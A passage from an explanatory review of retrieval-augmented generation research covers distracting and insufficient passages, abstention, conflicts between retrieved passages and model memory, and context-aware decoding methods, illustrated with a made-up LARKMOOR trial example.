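$$s(q, d) = \vec{q} \cdot \vec{d}$$

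Texts on the same subject tend to have similar embeddings, but comparing embeddings doesn't check whether a passage contains the answer. For example, a question about the color of Napoleon's horse closely matches a passage about the color of his first wife's horse. The FENWICK passage closely matches the LARKMOOR question for the same reason.

The text needed to answer a question may also look unlike the question. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, point out that a medical answer often depends on findings that distinguish one diagnosis from another, which the question may not mention. They collected 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and listed 1,924 statements that adequate answers must contain. Medical experts judged whether each of the top 16 passages retrieved for a question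 supported any of its statements. Only 21.8% of the passages did, and 31% of the questions had no supporting passage. A search on whether poison ivy is contagious returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama-3.1-8B used them in its answer.

### Mistaking a topical match for support

*MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that store notes from past conversations and retrieve them later. Its error scheme includes several ways a system can answer a question when the conversations don't contain the answer. The examples below are illustrations the researchers wrote for a judge model, not recorded outputs.

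| Error class | Question | Retrieved notes | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive retrieval | What is the user's blood type? | The user exercises regularly and had a health check-up last year | O+ |
| Context overextension | What medication does the user take? | The user mentioned managing a chronic condition | Metformin, daily |
| Hallucinated reasoning chain | Does the user prefer remote work? | The user mentioned that commuting takes time | Yes, strongly |
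| Parametric memory intrusion | What is the user's favorite book? | Nothing relevant | *Atomic Habits* |
| Unanswerable recognition failure | How many siblings does the user have? | Nothing | Two |

In the blood-type example, both notes concern the user's health, and a check-up might well include a blood test. Neither note gives a blood type, so "O+" is a confabulation that the topic makes plausible. In the medication example, the note does provide a clue, but it is far too weak to identify a drug.

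These examples don't show how common each error is. Ha and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify a sample of 300 wrong answers from existing memory systems. Among answers to unanswerable questions, they traced 97.7% of the errors to the note-writing stage, leaving at most 2.3% for all later failures, including mistaken topical matches. But their procedure checks the stored notes first and accepts even a loosely related note as the source of an error. A note about a check-up could meet that test, so some mistaken topical matches may have been counted as note-writing errors.

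Another of their results suggests that extra notes do encourage a system to answer. When their own system retrieved more notes per question, its average accuracy rose, but it did worse on questions it should have declined to answer.

### Related documents and random ones

Cuconasu and colleagues tested whether related documents do more harm than unrelated ones. They gave four small models 10,000 questions, each with a document containing the answer. They then added either the highest-ranked documents that lacked the answer or random Wikipedia passages. The results for Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, were:

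| Documents added | Related, answer near the question | Random, answer near the question | Related, answer far from the question | Random, answer far from the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4% | 56.4% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| 1 | 42.8% | 48.6% | 45.9% | 47.3% |
| 4 | 38.0% | 52.2% | 27.5% | 31.1% |
| 18 | 37.8% | 55.9% | 23.5% | 34.7% |

Related documents lowered accuracy more than random ones in every comparison. One question was who owned the Millennium Falcon, a spaceship in *Star Wars*, before Han Solo. According to the document containing the answer, Solo won it from Lando Calrissian. The model answered "Han Solo" when the prompt also included two other documents about Solo and the ship, but it answered correctly when random documents replaced those two.

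A single related document that lacked the answer lowered Llama 2's accuracy to 40.7%, even when a retriever trained specifically to reject such documents had chosen it.

The paper is better known for reporting that random documents can raise accuracy by up to 35%. That figure is a relative gain. Llama 2's accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points when the researchers added random documents to four retrieved ones. As the table shows, random documents also lowered accuracy when the right document was placed far from the question. The researchers suggest that random text may stop the model's attention from narrowing too much, but did not establish this. The models are now old, and the researchers had compressed them to save memory.

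*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu et al., 2026) made a similar comparison with newer models and much longer documents. It used 270 questions about 85 source documents and always included the source. Each source was matched with four documents on the same topic that did not contain the answer. The random documents were the related documents from other questions, so both kinds came from the same pool and had 10 to 40 pages each.

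| Documents in the prompt | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 76.3% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| Source and 2 related | 73.7% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
| Source and 2 random | 76.7% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| Source and 4 related | 70.7% | 72.6% | 68.2% |
| Source and 4 random | 74.8% | 71.1% | 70.7% |

Only GPT-5 mini did worse with related documents at both sizes (two and four documents). The gaps were 3.0 and 4.1 points, or about 8 and 11 questions, and would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.016 for both sizes together). Gemini and Grok had small gaps that changed direction between two documents and four.

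The related documents also made the prompts slightly longer, by about 28,000 characters with two documents and 21,000 with four. Going from two random documents to four added about 112,000 characters and lowered GPT-5 mini's score by 1.9 points. At that rate, the extra length would account for only about half a point of each gap.

Luo and colleagues counted refusals as wrong, so GPT-5 mini could have lost some points by replying that a question was "not answerable" rather than by using details from the wrong document.

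### What makes a passage distracting

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure how strongly a single passage tempts a model to answer. They select passages that lack the answer and tell the model to write "NO-RESPONSE" if a passage doesn't contain it. The distracting effect of passage *p* for question *q* is the probability that the model does anything else:

$$\text{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

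A model that ignores the instruction and recalls the right answer also gets a high score. The researchers therefore use the score mainly to compare passages for the same question, since recall should affect those passages' scores about equally.

Largely the same passages distracted all seven models tested, which had 3 to 70 billion parameters. Passages that a search ranked higher were more distracting on average. Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders search results, made the top passages even more distracting. A better search system removes the obvious mismatches, so the irrelevant passages that remain near the top are those that look most like answers.

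The researchers also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four types of distracting passage:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Related topic | The birth date of Abraham Lincoln's son, for a question about when Lincoln was born |
| Hypothetical | An imagined Roman custom, for a question about fifth-anniversary gifts |
| Negation | A wrong answer presented as a common misconception |
| Modal statement | A wrong answer presented as something that may be true |

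Passages that only shared the topic were the least distracting of the four kinds, and modal statements were the most distracting on average. Sharing the topic may therefore matter less than offering an answer to the question, even a doubtful one. If the question asks for LARKMOOR's ratio, a passage that clearly gives 0.81 as FENWICK's result should then be less distracting than one suggesting that LARKMOOR's ratio "may have been" 0.81. However, passages from ordinary search were among the most distracting in every collection.

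Distracting passages also lowered accuracy when the model was given a passage that contained the answer. Adding a distracting passage with a score above 0.8 lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points, depending on the model, while adding one with a score below 0.2 lowered it by 0.5 to 5.4 points. For Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, accuracy fell from 81.1% to 75.2% with the more distracting passages.

In one example, the right passage connected Willie Nelson's song "On the Road Again" with the film *Honeysuckle Rose*. A second passage mentioned a different film, *Smokey and the Bandit II*, but described the connection as a misconception. Falcon-3-3B still answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The second passage had a distracting effect of 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B but only 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B.

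Training can reduce the harm. The researchers trained one version of Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary search results and another on highly distracting passages. On test questions without a relevant passage, the version trained on distracting passages answered 32.0% correctly, compared with 21.0% for the other. With a relevant passage, it did slightly worse, at 59.8% compared with 62.4%. Since no relevant passage supported the extra correct answers, the training probably taught the model to answer from memory rather than decline.

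### When passages contain enough to answer

A passage can be relevant to a question without containing enough information to answer it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question's context as sufficient if the information in it allows a plausible answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The passage becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

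Passages can be sufficient even if the answer they support is false. For a question about LARKMOOR's hazard ratio, an outdated passage with the wrong figure would be sufficient, but a passage about FENWICK would not, even if it were accurate. A system can therefore judge sufficiency before anyone knows the right answer. Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the question, the passages and one worked example, and its judgments matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Checking only whether the known correct answer appeared in the passages matched the labels on 81%.

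They then compared how five models answered the hand-labelled questions:

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
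| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

On the 52 hand-labelled questions with insufficient context, every model abstained more often than it answered wrongly. With so few questions, each one changes a percentage by about 2 points. The result doesn't fit well with the paper's main claim that models tend to answer wrongly instead of abstaining. That claim comes from larger datasets that Gemini labelled, especially those with questions requiring several steps. The balance between abstaining and guessing evidently depends on the questions as well as the model.

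Adding passages also made models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% without passages to 52% with them, and GPT-4o's fell from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of the decline is desirable, because many of the passages contained the answer. The researchers suspect that having any passage also makes a model more confident.

### Correct answers from insufficient passages

On the larger collections, models often answered correctly even when the context was insufficient. On MuSiQue, whose questions take two to four steps, GPT-4o was right 61.4% of the time with insufficient context and 83.4% with sufficient context. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 40.4% and 74.0%.

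Memory explains many of these answers, but some remained after the researchers removed questions that a model could answer without passages. They sorted these cases into eight types. A model has an even chance of guessing a yes-or-no question correctly, and it can also guess well when a question offers two options, such as which of two bands has more members. It may choose the intended reading of an ambiguous question, or follow a longer chain of reasoning than the labelling model could. Sometimes the labelling or grading model was wrong.

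In other cases, the model combined information from the passages with what it had learned in training. One question was what role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The passages listed actresses but not their roles in the series, so the model had to know the role from training. Deleting the passages could stop the model from giving such an answer, even though it did not borrow the role from them.

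### Answering selectively

A system that declines whenever its passages are insufficient would lose many correct answers. On MuSiQue, the passages were insufficient for 55.4% of the questions. GPT-4o answered 61.4% of those correctly, so declining them all would have discarded nearly half of its correct answers.

Joren and colleagues therefore combine sufficiency with the model's confidence. For open models, they sample 20 answers to each question and ask the model five times whether an answer is correct. For commercial models, where that would cost too much, they ask the model to state a probability along with its answer. A smaller model labels the context as sufficient or not. Logistic regression then estimates the risk of a wrong answer from the confidence *c* and the sufficiency label *s*, which is 1 or 0:

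$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 c + b_2 s)}}$$

The weights *b* come from examples with known outcomes. The system answers only when the estimated risk is below a chosen limit. A hospital might set a low limit and accept more refusals, while a system for casual questions could allow more risk.

The researchers compared this method with one that used confidence alone, at the same share of questions answered. On HotpotQA, which also has multi-step questions, accuracy on the answered questions was more than 10 points higher with this method for Gemma 2 27B when it answered only its safest questions. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gain was more than 5 points when it answered about 70% of the questions. On MuSiQue, the sufficiency label did not improve accuracy for Gemma, which got most questions wrong.

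Training a model to abstain worked less well. The researchers trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 MuSiQue examples and replaced the answer with "I don't know" in 400 that had insufficient context. After training, the model's abstentions fell from 11.8% to 2.2% of test questions, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

### Does one true fact make a wrong answer more confident?

Passages often supply only one step of a multi-step answer. A three-step question might require finding a film's director, then the director's birthplace, then the river that runs through it. Lathkar (2026), in *Anchored Confabulation*, proposes that one confirmed step can be worse than none, because the model builds on it and fills in the other steps from memory with more confidence.

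In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 160 three-step questions from MuSiQue using retrieved passages. Lathkar added between zero and three of the true intermediate facts to the prompt and calculated a measure called parametric hallucination confidence (PHC):

$$\text{PHC} = \text{AUC}(\text{conf}(A), G^*)$$

Here conf(*A*) is the model's confidence in its answer. *G*\* is 1 for questions where a system that searches a graph of linked facts scored higher than the ordinary RAG system, and 0 for the others. The AUC is the probability that the model is more confident on a random question with *G*\* = 1 than on a random question with *G*\* = 0, so 0.5 is chance level.

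| True facts added | PHC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.613 |
| 1 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 0.595 |
| 3 | 0.536 |

The value rises with one fact and then falls. When Lathkar supplied one fact without the retrieved passages, the value was 0.534, close to chance, so the rise seems to require both the fact and the passages.

However, a confident correct answer can raise PHC just as a confident error does. Lathkar fixed *G*\* before adding any facts, so PHC would rise even if a true fact led the model to a confident correct answer on a question that ordinary RAG had failed.

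It also infers confidence from wording, by counting hedging phrases and named entities. Adding a fact to the prompt gives the model another name to repeat, which could make its answer look more confident. PHC also depends heavily on how confidence is measured. With one fact supplied, GPT-4o's PHC was 0.564 using wording and 0.684 using the model's own confidence ratings, a difference nearly three times the size of the rise from 0.613 to 0.656.

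The rise from 0.613 to 0.656 is also small for a sample of 160 questions. The graph-based system did better on 99 of them, and with groups of 99 and 61, a standard formula gives each PHC value a margin of error of about ±0.09. Using the same questions in every condition makes the comparison more precise, but a rise of 0.043 would stand out from chance only if the confidence scores were very similar across conditions. The reported significance tests compare each value with 0.5, not the two values with each other.

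Other models gave mixed results. Claude Haiku's value peaked with two facts instead of one, and Llama-3.1-8B's did not rise with one fact. In a system that searched repeatedly, GPT-4o's value fell from 0.575 before the first extra search to 0.557 after it, although Lathkar had predicted a rise. Lathkar attributes these differences to the models' abilities, which is possible, but offered that explanation only after the results were in.

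Lathkar also proposes a law for how many facts trigger the effect in a question with *n* steps:

$$k^*(n) = \lfloor n/3 \rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down, so the law gives zero facts for two steps, one for three or four steps, and two for six. Adding one fact to two-step questions changed PHC from 0.682 to 0.676, which fits the law. For four-step questions, the law predicts a weaker rise, but PHC fell from 0.672 to 0.649. Six-step questions remain untested. The law therefore rests on a single small rise, which it was designed to explain.

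One true fact may still lead a model to invent the rest. A more direct test would grade each new answer and count the confident wrong ones as the number of facts increases.

### Effects on medical answers

Kim and colleagues traced evidence from the search results to the finished answers. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B each answered the 200 medical questions with and without retrieved passages. Eighteen medical experts made 80,482 judgments about the passages, the sources the models cited and the answers.

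| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cited passages that were relevant | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| Relevant passages that the model cited | 48.5% | 27.4% |
| Factual responses without passages | 68.0% | 39.5% |
| Factual responses with passages | 62.0% | 38.5% |

More than half of the passages that both models cited were irrelevant. This was better than chance, since only about 22% of all the passages were relevant. These figures cover only citations, and a model may use a passage without citing it.

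Retrieval lowered GPT-4o's factuality by 6 points (12 of 200 responses) and changed Llama's by only two responses. Experts agreed only moderately on factuality, so small differences are uncertain. In one error, GPT-4o gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that had used that dose but had not examined whether it was safe.

Statements were less often factual when they cited an irrelevant passage than when they cited a relevant one (85.3% vs. 94.0% for Llama, and 95.2% vs. 97.1% for GPT-4o). The irrelevant passages may not have caused the errors, because harder questions could lead to both failed searches and more errors.

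Comparing answers with and without passages gives better evidence of a cause. When the search failed to retrieve support for a required statement, Llama included the statement in 39.4% of cases, compared with 46.7% when it answered the same questions without passages. The unhelpful passages therefore seem to have led Llama to leave out information it could otherwise have provided. GPT-4o's rate fell less, from 58.1% to 56.4%.

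Stronger models had the same problem. On five sets of medical exam questions, ordinary retrieval lowered accuracy for six of the nine models tested. GPT-5.4 lost 2.6 points on those questions and 5.0 points on difficult published cases. Kim and colleagues suggest that stronger models already contain most of the information in the passages, so the passages add little but can still mislead them.

The researchers then had the model write out its reasoning to guide a new search, and used a filter trained on the experts' judgments to remove passages that looked irrelevant. GPT-5.4 recovered most of its losses but still scored 1.0 point lower on both sets of questions than it did without retrieval. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.6 points higher on the exam questions than it did without retrieval.

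A search based on the model's own reasoning can also repeat the model's mistakes. In one case, the model's initial guess was that a child had a parvovirus infection. The new search targeted parvovirus and returned nothing on ehrlichiosis, the correct diagnosis.

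## Which source wins when a passage contradicts the model's memory

When an edited passage contradicts the model's memory, researchers can tell which source the model used because the two give different answers. For example, the passage might give LARKMOOR's enrollment as 398 when the model remembers 412. Which answer the model gives depends on the model, the size of the edit and the instructions in the prompt. Researchers also have to check that the model can produce 412 without the passage, which the earliest studies did not always do.

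### Replacing one answer with another

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) automated this kind of edit in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* and called it entity substitution. Their program looked for questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organization or location. It then replaced every mention of the answer in the passage, usually with another answer of the same type. In a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917, the program changed "Germany" to "Taiwan". When asked whom the US fought in World War I, the model still answered Germany.

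The researchers kept only questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage. They then calculated a memorization ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

*p*ₒ is the share of questions for which the model gave the original answer despite the edit, and *p*ₛ is the share for which it gave the substituted one. A ratio of 0 means the model never gave the original answer.

The experiments used versions of T5, an older model, trained to answer questions from a single passage. The version trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substituted answer more than half the time. It returned to the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and a version trained on news questions did so in up to 75%. Larger models relied more on memory. On questions like those in their training, the ratio rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

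When the passage contradicted the model's memory, many answers matched neither. The researchers read 40 of these answers and classed 47.5% as invented. In one case, the edited passage gave "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco", and the model answered "the oiled bird". The correct translation is "the crazy chicken".

Training explains part of these models' reliance on memory. Models trained with poorer search results gave the original answer more often, presumably because they had learned that passages often lack the answer. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that a model trained with several passages per question had a memorization ratio below 3.6% on Natural Questions and below 8.5% on TriviaQA. When Longpre and colleagues added edited passages to the training data, the ratio fell from 27.1% to 1.9% on new questions whose answers had appeared in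 training.

*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a low ratio doesn't show whether the model favored the passage over its memory or never learned the original answer. Longpre and colleagues' filter doesn't solve this, because a model that never learned the original answer can copy it from the original passage. Later studies therefore first test the model on each question closed-book, without a passage.

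### ClashEval: larger and smaller edits

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, changed answers by different amounts to see when a model stops believing the passage. (This is a different Wu from the first author of the retrieval-head study.) They gave six models more than 1,200 questions from six domains:

| Domain | Questions | Edits to the answer in the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | 249 | Multiplied by ten factors, from 0.1 to 10 |
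| Figures in news stories | 238 | Multiplied by the same factors |
| Olympic records | 191 | Multiplied by the same factors |
| Years | 200 | Moved by up to 100 years in either direction |
| Names | 200 | Slight, significant or comical change |
| Places | 200 | Slight, significant or comical change |

A slight change might turn Bob Green into Rob Greene, while a comical one might turn him into Blob Lawnface.

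One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. Without a passage, GPT-4o answered 20 mg, but the reference source listed 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 30 mg when the passage listed 30 mg, and 45 mg when an edited passage listed 45 mg. When the passage listed 3, 12 or 300 mg, GPT-4o answered 20 mg again.

In all six domains, models followed the passage less often when its value was further from their closed-book answer and when they had given that answer a higher probability. Each 10-point rise in that probability went with a drop of 1 to 4.5 points in how often they followed the passage, depending on the domain.

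The evidence is stronger for the effect of distance than for the effect of the model's confidence, because Wu and colleagues varied the distance themselves but only observed the confidence. Questions that a model answers confidently may also differ in other ways. The distance measure is flawed, though, because the text describes it as distance from the model's own answer, while the graphs use distance from the correct value. The two differ whenever the model was wrong.

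If these patterns hold for LARKMOOR, a model that remembers a hazard ratio of 0.74 would probably reject a passage that misprints it as 7.4. It would be more likely to copy a misprint of 0.77, and readers are also less likely to notice such small errors.

The six models tested, all now old, also differed in how well they told correct passages from wrong ones. When the closed-book answer was right and the passage was wrong, GPT-4o gave the passage's answer 60.8% of the time, compared with 31.3% for Claude Opus. When only the passage was right, both models gave its answer about 90% of the time.

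Most RAG prompts contain more than one passage, so the researchers also added four related documents to each prompt. GPT-4o then adopted the false value in 38.3% of cases, down from 58.2%. Its use of correct passages also fell, from 90.3% to 86.8%, and Claude Opus's fell from 90.1% to 77.8%.

### RAG-Stress: recent models and two instructions

*RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on fifteen systems in October 2026. Seven are models that companies offer through an online interface (API), including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. Four are open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The other four are search agents, trained to search and use the results through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes. The researchers turned off live search and gave every system fixed passages.

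For each question, they edited one assertion so that it supported a chosen wrong answer, called the foil. Their illustration is a made-up institute founded in Northbridge, which the edited passage places in Southbridge. They asked every question closed-book first and calculated a misleading rate:

$$\text{MR} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{q \in K} \mathbf{1}\big[\,a_q \text{ matches the foil and not the correct answer}\,\big]$$

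*K* is the set of questions that the system answered correctly closed-book, and *a* is its answer when given the edited passage. The term in brackets equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If a system answered 700 questions correctly closed-book and switched to the foil on 140 of them, its misleading rate would be 20%.

The prompt contained one of two instructions. The strict one told the system to treat the documents as the "primary source of truth", even if they appeared mistaken. The soft one told it to prefer its own knowledge if the documents conflicted with well-known facts. The average misleading rates on TriviaQA were:

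| Systems | Instruction | Answer at beginning of passage | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API models | Strict | 20.3% | 20.2% | 25.3% |
| API models | Soft | 8.6% | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| Small open models | Strict | 34.5% | 34.1% | 42.5% |
| Small open models | Soft | 22.9% | 22.5% | 28.1% |
| Search agents | Strict | 47.7% | 44.2% | 52.2% |
| Search agents | Soft | 36.9% | 35.7% | 40.1% |

The strict instruction raised the rate for every system on three question sets, by an average of 10.9 to 13.5 points per set. It also raised the rate on medical exam questions, where the API models averaged 24.0% with the strict instruction and 11.1% with the soft one. This increase is expected because the strict instruction asks for this behavior. But even with the soft instruction, API models gave the foil on about one in ten questions that they had just answered correctly.

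Differences between the groups are harder to interpret. Each system has its own set *K*, so the systems faced different questions. The search agents' high rates could come from training to rely on search results, but these agents also differ from the other systems in other ways.

An answer also seems to have a stronger effect at the end of a passage when the prompt tells the model to trust documents. Zhou and colleagues moved the sentence containing the answer within its passage and kept the passages in the same order. With this strict instruction, the average rate on TriviaQA across all fifteen systems was 31.4% when the answer was at the beginning, 30.3% in the middle and 37.0% at the end. In a separate check of two models on 300 questions with the same instruction, the rates were 10.9 and 9.6 points higher at the end than in the middle. Differences between the beginning and the middle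 could have been chance, as could all position differences with the soft instruction. The experiment doesn't explain why the end had a stronger effect.

### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding strengthens a passage's influence by changing the scores from which the system picks each token, rather than by adding an instruction or changing hidden states as Farahani and colleagues did. Shi, Han and colleagues proposed it in *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023) after finding that models often kept to outdated answers. LLaMA, for instance, answered that Argentina had won two World Cups even when the prompt listed its wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022.

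At each step, the system scores the possible next tokens twice, once with the passage in the prompt and once without it. It then combines the scores:

$$s_{\text{new}}(y) = (1+\alpha)\,s(y \mid c, x) - \alpha\,s(y \mid x)$$

Here *y* is a candidate token, *c* is the passage, and *x* is the question with the answer so far. The formula gives extra weight to tokens whose scores rise when the passage is present. Setting *α* to 0 gives ordinary decoding, and a larger *α* gives the passage more influence. Shi and colleagues set *α* to 1 for questions where the passage contradicted the model's memory.

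Suppose the model remembers 412 and the passage says 398. With invented scores and *α* = 1, the calculation might be:

| Candidate | Score with passage | Score without passage | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 | 5 | 5 | 2 × 5 − 5 = 5 |
| 398 | 4 | 1 | 2 × 4 − 1 = 7 |

Ordinary decoding would favor 412 by one point. Context-aware decoding favors 398 by two.

On questions with substituted answers, the method raised the share of LLaMA-30B's answers that matched the edited passage from 9.6% to 37.7%. FLAN-T5, which was trained to follow instructions, gained much less. Its larger version rose from 73.0% to 77.1% but did slightly worse on the original questions.

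### What context-aware decoding costs

The method can cause errors when the passage and the model's memory agree. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, tested this with Llama-3-70B by writing the model's own closed-book answers into the passages. They compared the results with those for substituted answers:

| Decoding method | Passage contradicts memory | Passage agrees with memory |
|---|---|---|
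| Ordinary | 51.6% | 88.2% |
| Context-aware | 79.6% | 64.0% |
| AdaCAD | 62.8% | 86.4% |

A passage changes the scores of many words, including irrelevant ones, and the formula amplifies all of these changes. In one example, Wang and colleagues asked how many steps the CN Tower has, and context-aware decoding answered with the time a man had taken to climb the stairs.

Contextual entrainment could make this worse. Suppose LARKMOOR's passage and the model's memory both give a hazard ratio of 0.74, and a neighboring passage gives FENWICK's 0.81. Treat each figure as one token, and suppose the passages raise the score of 0.74 from 5 to 6 and the score of 0.81 from 0 to 4, the latter only because 0.81 appears in the prompt. With *α* = 1, the new scores are 7 for 0.74 and 8 for 0.81. The system would write FENWICK's figure, even though ordinary decoding favored the correct one by 6 to 4.

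Wang and colleagues' own method, AdaCAD, sets *α* at each token to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions with and without the passage. When the predictions are similar, *α* is small and the formula has little effect. AdaCAD avoids most of the loss when the passage and the model's memory agree, but gives up more than half of the gain when they conflict.

Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, tested passages that contained a plausible wrong answer, such as a nearby year, but not the right one. Llama-3.1-8B answered 60.4% of these questions correctly without a passage. With the passage, it answered 36.2% correctly using ordinary decoding and 11.4% using context-aware decoding. These figures count only answers that exactly match the expected wording. When GPT-4o mini graded answers by meaning, context-aware decoding still scored lower than ordinary decoding,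 but the gap was smaller (32.5% versus 51.3%).

Context-aware decoding can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, even when the passage states the right answer. One question asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model answered Michael Gambon both without a passage and with one that named him. With context-aware decoding, it answered Richard Harris, the actor who had died.

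Tao and Agrawal propose usually choosing one source at each token instead of blending the two. If the model's predictions with and without the passage are similar, and the one without it is confident, their system uses the prediction without the passage. Otherwise it uses the prediction with the passage, unless that prediction is uncertain, in which case it blends the two. This happened for about 1% to 2% of tokens. On the misleading passages, the method scored 66.0% by exact match but 52.2% when graded by meaning, barely above ordinary decoding.

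*Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) reports that adding 30% irrelevant passages lowered performance by 3.4% with context-aware decoding and 1.1% with ordinary decoding. All these methods also need access to the model's token scores, which many commercial services don't provide.

### Following a passage and being right

Shi and colleagues count the answer substituted into the passage as correct because they are testing whether the model follows the passage, while Zhou and colleagues count it as an error. Both choices are reasonable, because an answer that follows the passage is right only if the passage is accurate.

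*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, a University of Waterloo thesis, tested six models on health questions, using documents of varying reliability. The models' agreement with the correct answers was close to the maximum when the documents were helpful, but could drop close to zero when they were written to mislead. Adding even one helpful document to a misleading set improved the answers substantially.

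A stricter instruction might still be worthwhile if it led models to accept more corrections when their memory was wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested this in a separate audit of compressed versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 500 trivia questions. They measured harmful replacement, the rate at which a model that knew the answer switched to the wrong one inserted in an edited passage, and correction, the rate at which a model that had failed without a passage answered correctly when given an unedited one.

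| Model and measure | Questions | Soft | Strict | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, harmful replacement | 338 | 50.5% | 64.5% | +14.0 (11.1 to 17.0) |
| Llama-3-8B, correction | 162 | 72.4% | 70.4% | −2.1 (−5.1 to 1.0) |
| Qwen3-8B, harmful replacement | 259 | 54.2% | 63.8% | +9.7 (6.8 to 12.6) |
| Qwen3-8B, correction | 241 | 72.9% | 73.0% | +0.1 (−1.5 to 1.8) |

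The strict instruction clearly led the models to replace more correct answers with wrong ones from the passage, but it was not shown to help them correct more of their own errors. The edits to the passages caused these wrong answers, since the models gave the planted wrong answer in at most 0.3% of cases when the passages were unedited. In ClashEval, models that were unsure of an answer tended to follow the passage anyway, which may be why a stricter instruction had little room to improve correction. The audit covers only two small models and doesn't rule out a small gain.

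The audit also shows that the rates depend on the test. With the strict instruction, Llama-3-8B's misleading rate was between 35.0% and 44.5% in the main TriviaQA experiment but 64.5% in the audit. The audit used other questions and moved whole passages instead of sentences. The effect of the instruction varied less, at 12.3 points in the main experiment and 14.0 in the audit.

Relying more on memory can also make a model reject correct passages. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question with and without the passage, then chose between the two answers by comparing how probable each was relative to other answers produced the same way. Accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but errors from rejecting a correct passage rose from 2.1% to 8.5%.

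Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, let the user's instruction decide which way to lean. Their method adjusts the probability of each token:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{user}}(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{passage}}(y)}{p_{\text{memory}}(y)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

The method takes its three probabilities from the user's original prompt, a prompt that tells the model to follow the passage, and closed-book prompts. A positive *λ* favors the passage, and a negative one favors memory. The method starts with a 90% preference for the passage if the user asks for an answer strictly from the documents, or 30% if the user warns that the documents may be misleading. The model's confidence can then shift this preference. The method has little effect when the passage and memory predict similar tokens.

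With the warning, the method recovered the true answer up to 65.4 percentage points more often than ordinary RAG. However, the passages in those tests were deliberately false, so favoring memory was usually the right choice. If a passage gave LARKMOOR's corrected patient count, the same setting could make the model answer with the outdated number from memory.

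## How a trial name or identifier draws on the model's memory

A trial's name in a RAG prompt helps the model find the right text, because attention heads can match "LARKMOOR" in the question with "LARKMOOR" in a passage. The name also acts as a cue for anything the model learned about that trial in training. A registry number or a DOI (digital object identifier), the permanent code of a published article, can have both effects. This makes real trials awkward to test with, because the name that leads the model to a figure in the passage, such as 412, may also cue it to recall the same figure from training.

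### How a model recognizes a name

Models seem to have an internal signal for whether they recognize a name. To find it, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and left out the cases in between.

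They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that approximates a hidden state *x* as a sum of directions from a large learned set:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\,d_j$$

Each direction *d* is a feature, and its activation *a* measures how strongly it is present. Most activations are zero, so only a few features describe any one hidden state. For each feature, the researchers calculated how much more often it was active on unknown names than on known ones:

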